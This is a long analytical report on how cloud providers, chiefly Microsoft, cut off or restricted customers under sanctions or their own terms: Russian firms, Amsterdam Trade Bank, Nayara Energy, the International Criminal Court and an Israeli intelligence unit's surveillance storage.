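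The only subscriptions Softline reported as stopping in May were Power BI, Project and Visio. The first two fit the EU's categories exactly, and Visio, a program for drawing diagrams, plausibly fits the second category. Softline insisted that Azure, Teams and other products would follow. A year later, Ukrainska Pravda's *Microsoft exits Russian market as local subsidiary prepares for bankruptcy* (2025) still listed only those three as disconnected. Microsoft seems to have done roughly what the law required, somewhat late. The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says* (2024) adds that individual users were unaffected.

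The number of organisations that lost service is unclear. UNN's *More than half of the organizations in the Russian Federation have lost* gives two figures, more than 1,000 users and over half of Russian organisations, and the second can't be right if the first is roughly correct.

It is even less clear what AWS and Google did to existing customers that spring. Softline shared a letter from Amazon similar to Microsoft's, but AWS told The Record only that it had accepted no new Russian customers since March 2022 and that its policies had not changed. Much of what AWS sells is raw computing and storage, which the EU's ban did not cover.

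The US Treasury followed in June 2024, barring Americans from providing cloud services for the same two kinds of software to anyone in Russia, with exceptions that included subsidiaries of American companies. The ban took effect on 12 September, according to *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024) from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. Microsoft therefore made its largest known disconnection of Russian customers under European law, four months before its own government required one.

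### Russian replacements

Russian companies started looking for domestic providers before most of the Western announcements. In the week from 28 February 2022, the telecoms company MTS received ten times as many requests to move to its cloud as in an ordinary February week, and MegaFon reported a fivefold rise in demand, according to ICT.Moscow. Rostelecom, another telecoms company, noticed no increase. Yandex Cloud's *Results for H1 2022* (2022) records that customers switching from international providers mostly wanted basic infrastructure, which is the easiest product to replace.

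The Russian providers have since grown quickly:

- The cloud business of Yandex, Russia's main search company, took in 27.6 billion roubles in 2025, 3.5 times as much as in 2022, and had 51,000 customers, by the figures in its annual report (Yandex Cloud (2026)).
- Cloud.ru, which began as the cloud company of the state-controlled bank Sber, raised its revenue by 50 percent in 2025 to 76.5 billion roubles, according to AK&M's *Net profit Cloud.ru in 2025, it increased by 86%* (2026). It had been the market leader in 2024 with 28.9 percent.

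Cloud.ru's revenue for the year was a little under $1 billion, at about 80 roubles to the dollar. Google Cloud took in about that much every three days in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $30.7 billion.

The Western withdrawal explains only part of this growth. The research firm iKS-Consulting estimated that the Russian cloud infrastructure market grew by 36.3 percent in 2024, to 165.6 billion roubles, and gave demand for AI as the main reason, according to www1.ru's *В России зафиксирован рост облачных сервисов* (2024). Cloud spending was rising in most countries, so Yandex would have gained customers anyway. The rush in March 2022 is better evidence that customers were replacing Western providers, because it came within days of the invasion.

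Finished software was harder to replace. Up to 90 percent of Russia's corporate and state customers used Microsoft, according to The Record, and many were slow to move even after the companies announced their exits. Tele2 had replaced all its Microsoft products by the time the letter came. But large banks had no comparable Russian alternative to SAP and Oracle, and asked the government to let them delay the switch to domestic technology until 2027.

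Other Russian organisations kept using Western products without the makers' consent. BleepingComputer reported that many had bought Microsoft subscriptions through foreign accounts. The Record reported that state agencies and large companies were buying banned technology through intermediaries, including Cisco network equipment from resellers in Asia and Turkey. Oracle says that nobody may use its products in Russia, yet Yandex Cloud's report for 2025 presents its customer Mir Instrumenta's installation of Oracle's retail planning software on Yandex's machines as a success story.

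The rules leave some room for intermediaries. A European company may serve a Russian firm's foreign subsidiary as long as the Russian parent doesn't benefit, according to the European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026). From outside, a provider will often find it hard to tell who benefits. (Sanctions also disrupted cloud service for companies outside Russia with Russian owners, such as Amsterdam Trade Bank and the Indian refiner Nayara Energy.)

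### The effect on Russian AI

For most of the war, the EU's restrictions on cloud services targeted business management and design software and did not explicitly cover computing power. Under guidance that the European Commission updated in January 2026, European providers may not give Russian organisations access to AI models hosted on the providers' machines, platforms for training or running models, or rented accelerators, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update* (2026). AI developers need these services much more than they need accounting software.

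There seems to be no study of how much the withdrawal has set back Russian AI work, and the available figures cover only sales. Cloud.ru's revenue from AI services and the infrastructure for them rose from 23.7 billion roubles in 2024 to 41 billion in 2025. Yandex's AI platform nearly doubled its revenue to 2 billion. Russian companies can therefore still rent machines for AI, but revenue is a poor measure of how much computing they get, because it also rises when accelerators become scarce and expensive. A better test would be to compare the price of an hour on the same chip in Moscow and Frankfurt.

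Using AI models is probably less difficult. Yandex offers more than 30 of them, some its own and some open-source. Once a Russian provider has a copy of an open model, the model's Western maker can't switch it off.

### What the Russian state did

The withdrawal did not stop the war, and it's hard to see how it could have. A government at war was unlikely to give way over the loss of business software such as Power BI. Microsoft and SAP called for peace, but none of the five companies publicly named a step Russia could take to get service back, whereas Apple had told Parler what to fix. The Russian government was also hard to cut off, since AWS had refused its business for years and SAP could not turn off software that already ran on Russian computers.

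The EU and the US had the more modest aim of making Russian industry and arms production less efficient. The withdrawal may have partly achieved this, since companies had to move data, retrain staff and write off licences they had paid for. A Russian legal adviser also expected the loss of design software to slow the construction industry's move to digital tools. But nobody appears to have measured the effect on output, and the withdrawal was slow enough for the best-prepared firms to avoid much of the damage.

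Russia's policy on foreign software hardened. The government was already promoting domestic products, and by 2025 its digital ministry wanted to gradually restrict foreign cloud services that had Russian equivalents. That May, a businessman told President Vladimir Putin that Russians were still using Microsoft and Zoom, and Putin answered that Russia should "strangle" the Western technology companies that remained, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft had little local business left by then. Its Russian subsidiary's revenue had fallen from 6.9 billion roubles in 2021 to 161.6 million in 2024, and by the end of that week the subsidiary was preparing for bankruptcy.

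## What happens when sanctions reach a customer in another country?

In April 2022, Microsoft cut off a bank in Amsterdam about eight days after the United States put the bank on a sanctions list, yet it kept serving most of its business customers in Russia until 2024. A sanctions listing applies to a particular person or firm, while the EU's later software ban applied to kinds of product. Those under the listing government's law may not deal with anyone on the list, so an American provider has to obey an American listing wherever the customer is, even if the customer's own government has not sanctioned it.

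Governments often issue licences that permit some dealings with a sanctioned customer. General licences from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, let anyone continue the dealings they cover, sometimes for about a month so that suppliers can wind down. Whether a provider cut off more than it had to therefore depends on the licences as well as the sanctions. Microsoft has faced this problem with a Dutch bank, an Indian oil refiner and the International Criminal Court.

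### Amsterdam Trade Bank, April 2022

Amsterdam Trade Bank (ATB) had held a Dutch banking licence since 1994. It had about 23,000 private account holders, most in the Netherlands and nearly 6,000 in Germany, with some €700 million in guaranteed deposits. Alfa Bank, Russia's largest privately owned bank, held 78 percent of its shares. ATB was moving from commodity and shipping finance to online lending for small European firms. Early in the war, it issued a statement blaming Russia.

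Britain announced sanctions on Alfa Bank on 24 March, and the United States listed both Alfa Bank and ATB on 6 April. Each country allowed a 30-day transition, so the deadlines fell around 24 April and 6 May. These dates come from *Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Amsterdam Trade Bank N.V* (2022), a letter the Dutch central bank (DNB) sent to the finance minister on the day ATB failed. The EU had listed ATB's ultimate Russian owners but not ATB itself, as Wessels notes in *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies* (2023).

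Microsoft took ATB's systems offline around 14 April, eight days before the bankruptcy, according to *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie*, a note on the case by the Dutch law firm VBK. The bank and its staff lost their email. AWS gave notice that it would withdraw its cloud storage too. ATB wanted to close down in an orderly way, but it could not find a replacement for any of the departing suppliers that was able and willing to step in quickly. An attempt to sell the bank collapsed on the evening of 21 April. ATB filed for bankruptcy the next day, and the court granted it at once.

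People described ATB as solvent at the time, according to *Solvent but bankrupt*, a report in the trade finance magazine GTR. But its assets had fallen from €1.4 billion at the start of the war to €953 million, partly because worried customers had withdrawn their money.

The cloud was only one of several things ATB lost that month:

| What ATB lost | Who withdrew it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Email and other Microsoft systems | Microsoft | Around 14 April |
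| Cloud storage | AWS | Gave notice, then cooperated with the trustees |
| Other essential software | Mainly American licensors | Due to end by 6 May |
| Its own bank accounts | Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS | By the bankruptcy |
| Most outgoing payments | Several large Dutch banks | By the bankruptcy |
| Access to SEPA, the European payment system | An unnamed IT supplier | By the bankruptcy |
| British employees | The staff themselves, when a British licence expired | 23 April |

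In its bankruptcy request, ATB cited both the refusal of Dutch banks to carry out its payments and the coming loss of its software. Customers moved money in and out of their ATB savings accounts through current accounts at other banks, and some of those banks had stopped handling the transfers. A bank that can't pay its savers can't stay in business, even if its IT systems work. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, therefore put too much of the blame on the cloud in writing that ATB went bankrupt when Microsoft and AWS cut off its cloud services.

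Microsoft may still have made ATB's collapse worse. With working systems, ATB could have used the time until 6 May to repay savers or give a buyer the records needed to value the business. There is no evidence that the sale fell through because ATB lost its email, but the loss is unlikely to have helped.

### The trustees' case against Microsoft

The court appointed two trustees to take charge of ATB and find out what it owned and owed. Most of that information was in the cloud. To reassure suppliers, the trustees set up a foundation to act as an intermediary between the suppliers and the sanctioned bank. The supervising judge and the central bank had no objection. AWS accepted the arrangement and agreed to release 44 terabytes of data, Computable reported.

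Microsoft called the foundation a blatant attempt to get around the sanctions. It argued that nobody could force it to take criminal and financial risks, and that the trustees should first ask the American and European authorities for an exemption. The trustees' lawyer expected the exemption process to take at least six months.

The trustees sued under article 105b of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act. Since 2017, that article has required any business that holds a bankrupt's records, including records in the cloud, to hand them over in readable form. On 3 May 2022, an Amsterdam judge ordered Microsoft's Irish subsidiary to give the trustees full access within 48 hours and forbade it to delete anything. The penalty was €10 million for every day without access and for every deletion, up to a total of €100 million.

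The judge thought it implausible that Microsoft would run any significant risk by giving trustees access to a bankrupt company's files. He also thought thousands of creditors should not have to wait months for permits, and he accused Microsoft of playing hide-and-seek over which of its companies the trustees had to sue.

Microsoft probably went further than the law required, both in cutting ATB off so quickly and in refusing to release the records. The trustees said it could have kept serving ATB for a month after the American listing. Nothing seems to have obliged Microsoft to stop within the first eight days, with 22 left, though it could argue that a transition period is meant for ending a relationship. The refusal to release the records is harder to defend, because AWS, which is also American and faced the same listing, cooperated.

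Some risk remained, because a Dutch judge can't bind OFAC. VBK suggests that Microsoft may have deliberately waited for a court order so it could justify itself to the authorities afterwards. If so, the lawsuit gave Microsoft an easy way to protect itself, but the trustees had to wait for the order.

Wessels, who writes on insolvency law, doubts the ruling for another reason. The judge relied on the interests of ATB's account holders, but the Dutch deposit guarantee may already have covered all of them. The central bank had promised them access to their money, up to €100,000 each, within ten working days. This is a fair point about the savers, but anyone owed more than €100,000 still had to claim from the trustees, who could not judge claims properly without the bank's books.

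The order came 11 days after the bankruptcy, so it could return the records but was too late to save the bank. Nobody had asked a court about the cutoff while a ruling might still have helped the customers or the 93 employees in the Netherlands.

### Nayara Energy, July 2025

Nayara Energy's refinery at Vadinar, in the Indian state of Gujarat, can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day, about 8 percent of India's refining capacity. The company also has more than 6,000 filling stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft and a consortium that includes a Russian investment group each own 49.13 percent of Nayara.

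On 18 July 2025 the EU included Nayara Energy in its eighteenth package of sanctions against Russia. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost their work email and the company data they needed for daily work, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*. Nayara complained that it had received no notice and could not reach its own data or use products it held fully paid licences for. It turned to the Indian company Rediff for replacement email.

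The date the suspension began is uncertain. *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025), a report from the news agency PTI carried by Rediff, dates it to Monday 28 July. But the Delhi High Court issued notice on Nayara's petition that same Monday, so Nayara would have had to lose its service, prepare a lawsuit and get it before a judge in one day. An earlier start is more likely. Hydrocarbon Processing reports that Microsoft restored service on Wednesday 30 July, "days after" ending it, so the outage would have lasted between two and twelve days.

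Nayara claimed that Microsoft had broken their contract and asked the court, under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, for a temporary order restoring service, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). Microsoft restored all services at ten on the Wednesday morning, before the hearing. The judge recorded that the immediate complaint was settled, told Microsoft to deal with any further concerns, and left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred.

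The court disposed of Nayara's petition without having to decide whether a European sanctions listing entitled Microsoft to suspend an Indian customer. Nayara announced that the petition had been disposed of in its favour, and WorldECR's headline treats this as a ruling. The result was good for Nayara, but it leaves the next customer in the same position with no decision on that question to rely on.

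Given the timing, the petition probably made Microsoft act sooner. Microsoft's explanation instead cited "ongoing discussions with the European Union" about keeping Nayara's service going. An understanding with European officials may have mattered as much as the lawsuit, or Microsoft may have reconsidered how far the sanctions applied to it, but the company has not said which.

Nayara argued that Microsoft, an American company, was over-complying, because the sanctions came only from the EU and neither American nor Indian law required a suspension. WorldECR agrees about American and Indian law, but the argument leaves out Microsoft's European business. EU sanctions bind companies set up in the EU and business done there, and Microsoft has large subsidiaries in Europe, including the Irish one that the Amsterdam judge had ordered to open ATB's files. If any part of Nayara's service ran through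 a European subsidiary or data centre, Microsoft had a real legal problem. Microsoft restored the service quickly, which suggests that the problem was smaller than it first thought or that it could find a way around it. Even so, because Microsoft suspended the service before asking the EU, Nayara went without it while the legal question was unresolved.

As with ATB, the damage came mainly from causes other than the cloud. Nayara had to reduce its refining because it lacked fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts. Restoring email solved neither problem. After service returned, Nayara reported that its data were intact and that business had continued without disruption, which was a more favorable account than the one in its complaint.

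### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other grave international crimes. Most countries belong to it, but the United States and Israel do not. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that allowed sanctions on people at the court, beginning with its prosecutor, Karim Khan.

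In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied that Microsoft had never stopped serving the court. Both statements appear in *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026), an article from the news site Justice Info.

AP's story and Microsoft's denial can both be true. The story was about Khan's account and the denial was about the court, which could have remained a customer throughout even if Khan lost his account. A Microsoft spokesperson came close to confirming that he had. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* quotes the spokesperson as saying that the company had been in contact with the court throughout "the process that led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services".

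It is still disputed whether Microsoft disabled the account or the court's own administrators did so after Microsoft told them it could no longer serve Khan. Smith would not describe the circumstances, and the court declined to comment. In either case, Khan lost his email because an American supplier had to consider American sanctions, so the difference matters little for leverage.

Microsoft had a better legal excuse here than in the ATB case. The sanctions prohibit Americans from giving a listed person financial, material or technological services, and a breach can bring a fine of $1 million or 20 years in prison. The fine is trivial to Microsoft, but the prison term presumably worries its managers. Microsoft seems to have tried to do the minimum by removing one official and continuing to serve everyone else.

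Microsoft's lawyers later concluded that even this may have been unnecessary. According to heise online, the magazine WirtschaftsWoche reported their reasoning that Microsoft only provides a technical platform, so the customer decides which of its employees get accounts. Microsoft would therefore stay out of any similar case. By that reasoning, Khan could have kept his email. The theory is convenient for Microsoft, which needs European governments to trust it, and it has not been tested against a challenge from an American prosecutor.

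### What sanctioned officials have lost

The United States then sanctioned four judges in June 2025, two deputy prosecutors and two more judges in August, and another two judges in December. By September 2026 it had sanctioned 13 of the court's staff, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). By October, those sanctioned included the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan.

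These people can legally buy almost nothing from an American company unless a licence or exception covers it. When OFAC listed the judges Gocha Lordkipanidze and Erdenebalsuren Damdin in December, it gave anyone dealing with them, or with firms they owned, until 17 January 2026 to wind down those dealings. Any payment to them had to go into a blocked account in the United States, according to RegAlert's *Publication of International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations Web General License 11* (2026). The judges would own that money but could not spend it.

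Sanctioned officials also had trouble with ordinary European services. Nazhat Shameem Khan, a sanctioned deputy prosecutor at the International Criminal Court, told the Financial Times that the court had found emergency solutions for health insurance and banking. Nieuws.nl adds that the court had paid staff months in advance in case sanctions disrupted the payroll. These problems are more serious than losing a work email account, for which Karim Khan had a replacement.

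The listings also slowed the work of people who were not on them. Benjamin Thorne, a criminal law academic at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that the prosecutor's office worked more slowly for the first few months because nobody was sure what might breach the sanctions. Some staff reportedly lost access to whole case files. Thorne said the sanctions had not stopped the investigations.

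### The court's move to openDesk

The court had good reason to worry about Microsoft. A 2018 list of the court's five most-used programs included three Microsoft products. Herman von Hebel, who became the court's chief administrator in 2013, recalls that nobody discussed suppliers' nationality at the time. After the first sanctions, staff began backing up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop serving the court.

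On 31 October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk. Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* credits the story to the German newspaper Handelsblatt. openDesk is a set of open-source office programs from ZenDis, a company the German government founded in 2022. Because the code is open, a customer can have anyone competent run it, and the developer cannot turn it off.

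Microsoft didn't seem to be pushing the court out. That October it told the news site Euractiv that it valued the court as a customer and that nothing prevented it from continuing. Early in 2026, Justice Info found that the court was still using Microsoft during the transition. Nieuws.nl, citing the Financial Times, reported that by 25 September 2026 the court had replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, about eleven months after the announcement.

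A day earlier, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) had reported the reverse, that Microsoft had ended its work with the court because of American sanctions. The Financial Times version is more convincing because it draws on an interview with a deputy prosecutor about the court's preparations and fits a plan the court had confirmed the previous autumn. Vedomosti may have misreported the same news.

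The prosecutor's office also stores and analyses evidence in American cloud products. In 2022 the court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a company in Chicago, for a platform on which investigators review evidence. The next year the office began using eVault, from a company in Boston, as its central evidence store. CNews, a Russian trade publication, reported that the court decided in September 2026 to abandon all systems belonging to companies under American jurisdiction. Moving a large body of evidence without losing any of it, or the record of who has handled it, will probably be harder than replacing office software.

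Buying from a European provider may not protect a customer either. ProcoliX, a Dutch company that sells cloud services and secure email, turned down new contracts with the court that same month because it feared American sanctions, CNews reported. This is the clearest over-compliance in the three cases, since ProcoliX is not American and the United States had not yet listed the court as an institution. Its fear was understandable, though, because a small provider that needs American software or a dollar bank account can't risk finding out how broadly OFAC will enforce the sanctions. The Dutch government had been talking to the court's suppliers since at least December 2025 to prevent such refusals.

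### Sanctions on the whole court, October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the sanctions would cut off the court's resources and cripple its ability to operate. Lee and Quell (2026) reported for AP in *‘Piece by piece’* that the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies and financial services, and from using dollars, and that Americans had six months to end their business with it.

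Licences make the sanctions less severe for technology. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), the notice that added the court to the list, names four licences for dealings with the court. One covers telecommunications and enterprise software. The others cover pensions, matters to do with detainees, and a broader set of transactions. The broader licence lasts 180 days, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026), and expires in early April 2027.

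The software licence lets American companies continue to supply, develop and maintain enterprise software for the court. It has no end date, according to the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. Sputnik relayed the newspaper's report in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in the court's troubles, since the court has also issued a warrant for President Putin, but OFAC's notice confirms that the licence exists. Microsoft can therefore keep supplying the court, which had spent a year moving away from Microsoft before the sanctions came.

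The licence does not make the court's move a mistake, because OFAC can withdraw it at any time and the court could not have known in 2025 that it would be issued. The exemption may have been meant more to help American sellers than to help the court. A State Department spokesperson told de Volkskrant that sanctions often include exemptions when these serve American economic and security interests. Countries that support the court had also been warning Washington that sanctioning the court would hurt American companies.

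The licence also makes over-compliance easier to identify than it was in the ATB and Nayara cases. An American company that now stops maintaining the court's enterprise software is doing more than the sanctions require. Some companies may still stop if their lawyers are unsure whether a rented server or an evidence platform counts as "enterprise software", or if the bank that handles the court's payments refuses to continue.

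Unlike the listings of ATB and Nayara, this one came with something like a demand. The State Department said that the 180 days would give member countries time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns about the court. The American government is therefore threatening the governments that fund the court as much as the court's staff. Microsoft and Relativity would lose a customer if the threat were carried out, but they have no say in the terms.

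Courts can do less about this than about ATB's locked files. The article of Dutch law used to unlock those files applies to bankrupt companies, so it doesn't cover the International Criminal Court (ICC). A Dutch judge could perhaps order a supplier to return the ICC's data on other grounds, but could not make the United States remove the listing. Three of the sanctioned judges are suing the American government to overturn both their own listings and the executive order behind them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) identifies the same order as the legal ground for listing the ICC, so overturning it would remove that ground. As of November, the EU had not activated its blocking statute, a law that can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions. Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking*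 (2026) urged it that month to do so before the 180-day licence expires.

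## What did Microsoft's 2025 restriction of an Israeli military unit achieve?

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. Seven weeks earlier, journalists had reported that the unit was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft's managers made the decision themselves, because the company's terms of service forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. Amsterdam Trade Bank and Nayara Energy had lost their Microsoft services after governments put them on sanctions lists, but no government had listed Unit 8200. The unit seems to have moved the recordings within days of the journalists' report, so the restriction ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance but probably did little to stop it.

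### The store of phone calls

Unit 8200 is roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that Sariel won Nadella's support for giving the unit a customised, separate area within Azure. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. With Azure it could keep the calls of millions of people, and sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

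The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published these findings together on 6 August 2025. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on leaked Microsoft documents that the Guardian obtained. Three intelligence sources said the recordings had helped the army plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and had often led to arrests in the West Bank. Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

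By July 2025, according to the leaked documents, Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. Smaller amounts were in Ireland and Israel. Dozens of Israeli army units rented cloud services from Microsoft, so it is unclear how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200. The Guardian later reported that up to 8,000 terabytes left the Netherlands after its report, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. If all of that was the unit's, it made up about 70 percent of the Israeli military data held there.

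Microsoft replied that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians on its machines. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. This denial is hard to believe, since Microsoft had said three months earlier that it sold Azure and AI services to Israel's defence ministry.

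In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned in an internal legal opinion that France and Germany required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, which could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. It noted that the Netherlands was working on a similar law. The unit went ahead with the service anyway. Microsoft restricted the unit's access in 2025 without a court order.

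### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft had already conducted one internal review, after press reports about the Israeli army's use of its products and protests by its own staff. It also hired an outside firm for the review, which included interviews with dozens of employees and a reading of internal documents. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that the review had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

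The August report contained much more specific allegations, and on 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine them. Late in the week before the public announcement, a senior executive told the ministry that Microsoft would disable services supporting the surveillance project. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff of the decision on 25 September. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

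The unit therefore had about a week of formal notice. But it had known since 6 August that its storage was at risk, so in practice it had 50 days, far longer than Amazon gave Parler.

Smith did not name the unit. The Guardian's sources identified it, and also said that Microsoft had told Israeli officials the unit had violated Microsoft's terms (Davies and Abraham, 2025, *Israel/OPT*). Microsoft has been more guarded in public. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026, leaves the September findings unchanged. Microsoft says there that it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but doesn't disclose the ministry's answer.

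In October 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, and five other organisations raised another objection to the process. The same law firm had carried out the earlier review, which found nothing, and they asked how Microsoft would make sure the second was thorough. The second review did reach a different result, but Microsoft has published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how thorough it was.

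### What stayed on

Microsoft disabled individual services, the narrowest kind of cutoff. It said the cutoff covered "specified" subscriptions but has never published a list of them.

| Service | After 25 September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Certain cloud storage used by one unit | Disabled |
| Certain AI services used by the same unit | Disabled |
| The ministry's other Azure and AI services, including translation | Continued |
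| Other software and professional services, including Office and Windows licences | Continued |
| Cybersecurity work for Israel | Continued |

The restriction left a large gap. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products* reports that the Israeli army controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and that Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the army from moving the surveillance to one of them. Microsoft could presumably watch for a sudden jump in storage on another account, but a gradual move would be much harder to notice.

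The ministry kept some services that critics also considered abusive. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) alleges that Azure hosts critical parts of Al Minasseq, a system the ICCL calls central to Israel's control of Palestinians' movement.

### What a provider can see

A cloud provider knows from its own business records how much storage each of a customer's subscriptions uses and in which country, which AI services the customer is paying for, and what the customer has written to the provider's staff. Covington worked from records like these, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

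Providers cannot see some of what their customers do. In its May statement, Microsoft said that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what happened in the ministry's government cloud, which ran on other providers' machines. A review that finds no misuse on Azure therefore doesn't rule out misuse in either place.

Microsoft stores Azure customers' files on its own machines but has promised not to read them. Neither Microsoft nor Covington opened any of the ministry's files. Smith said the journalists had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments. The limit he described is a promise, but a customer can add a technical barrier by encrypting its files and keeping the keys.

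Without opening the files, Microsoft could see that the ministry stored a lot of data in the Netherlands and used AI services on some data. It could not tell whose voices were in the recordings or how the army had obtained them, because a bill for storing intercepted calls looks much the same as one for storing the army's own radio traffic.

This probably explains why the first review found nothing and the second, which also relied on Microsoft's internal records, found support for the allegations. By August the investigators knew which unit, which country and what kind of data to look for, so they could use business records to corroborate a specific accusation, though such records hadn't been enough to produce one. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and acknowledged that its sources outside Microsoft had helped the review.

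Customers benefit from Microsoft's promise not to look at their files. If Microsoft opened a government's files whenever a newspaper accused that government of wrongdoing, hospitals and banks would have good reason to keep their records elsewhere. But the promise also means that Microsoft largely can't enforce its ban on mass surveillance until somebody leaks information. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that the inquiry ended without anyone examining what the military had stored.

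Microsoft's employees may have known more than the company's records show. Microsoft engineers, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, worked with the unit every day in early 2022. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had not been told exactly what the data was. But the source said they knew the unit had run out of space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft denies that it knew what the data was.

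Both could be partly true if the people who guessed never told headquarters. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that the inquiry looked into whether Israeli employees felt torn between the company and the army. One of the five changes Microsoft announced in June 2026 concerns employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. An engineer with an Israeli clearance may be forbidden to tell a manager in Washington State what a project is for, which could leave the manager unable to act on what the engineer knows.

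The other changes are stricter checks before signing national security contracts, periodic reviews of how policies apply as circumstances change, better guidance for staff, and a channel for reporting concerns anonymously. The reporting channel seems the most promising, because it could bring Microsoft the kind of information it previously got from a newspaper. It will work only if employees trust it, and some may not. SecurityWeek reported that more than a dozen had been fired or arrested after protests over the company's work for Israel.

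### Where the data went

The unit had apparently moved much of the targeted data before Microsoft disabled the storage. Davies and Abraham reported that the unit seemed to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to put them on AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army responded to the Guardian's questions.

Microsoft has come close to confirming the second part. In December 2025 it said its investigation had ultimately led the customer to store the data with another provider, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025). Its June 2026 summary was vaguer, citing only "public reporting" that the ministry apparently planned to move to a competing cloud.

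The Irish Times was covering a complaint by the ICCL to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads on enforcing EU privacy law against Microsoft because the company's European headquarters is in Ireland. (*Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025), an AFP report in Al-Monitor, credits the complaint to the campaign group Eko.) The ICCL submitted screenshots from Microsoft whistleblowers and alleged that the transfer to Israel began on 7 August, the day after the article, and that Microsoft made it possible by greatly raising the limits on how much data the ministry could send to and from its storage at once. Microsoft opened its review only on 15 August. The ICCL concluded that Microsoft had effectively concealed evidence from European regulators.

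Microsoft answered that customers own their data, that moving it was this customer's choice, and that the move had not impeded its investigation. The last point is plausible, since Microsoft never intended to read the files, but it does less to answer the ICCL's complaint that regulators lost the chance to read them.

Whether Microsoft deliberately helped depends on who raised the limits and what they knew. A support engineer might have approved the request as routine, without knowing about the article. The help would have been deliberate if a manager knew what the data was and wanted it gone. The screenshots, as described in public, aren't enough to tell whether that happened. The Commission was still assessing the complaint in December 2025.

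Freezing the storage on 6 August would have prevented the unit from leaving with the recordings and made the cutoff much more damaging. But it would have locked an army out of its own intelligence files in wartime because of a newspaper article that Microsoft had not yet checked. Microsoft's treatment of Amsterdam Trade Bank's records shows how much harm a provider can do by holding on to data. Given what Microsoft knew that week, refusing to raise the limits until it had made some enquiries would have been a more reasonable middle course.

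### Why Microsoft acted

Several groups had been pressing Microsoft for months, and the order of events suggests that they mattered to different degrees.

No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, had been campaigning against Microsoft's Israeli contracts since at least 2024. An engineer interrupted chief executive Satya Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference in May 2025, and in August protesters got into president Brad Smith's office. The protests embarrassed Microsoft, but on their own they had led only to the May review, which cleared the company.

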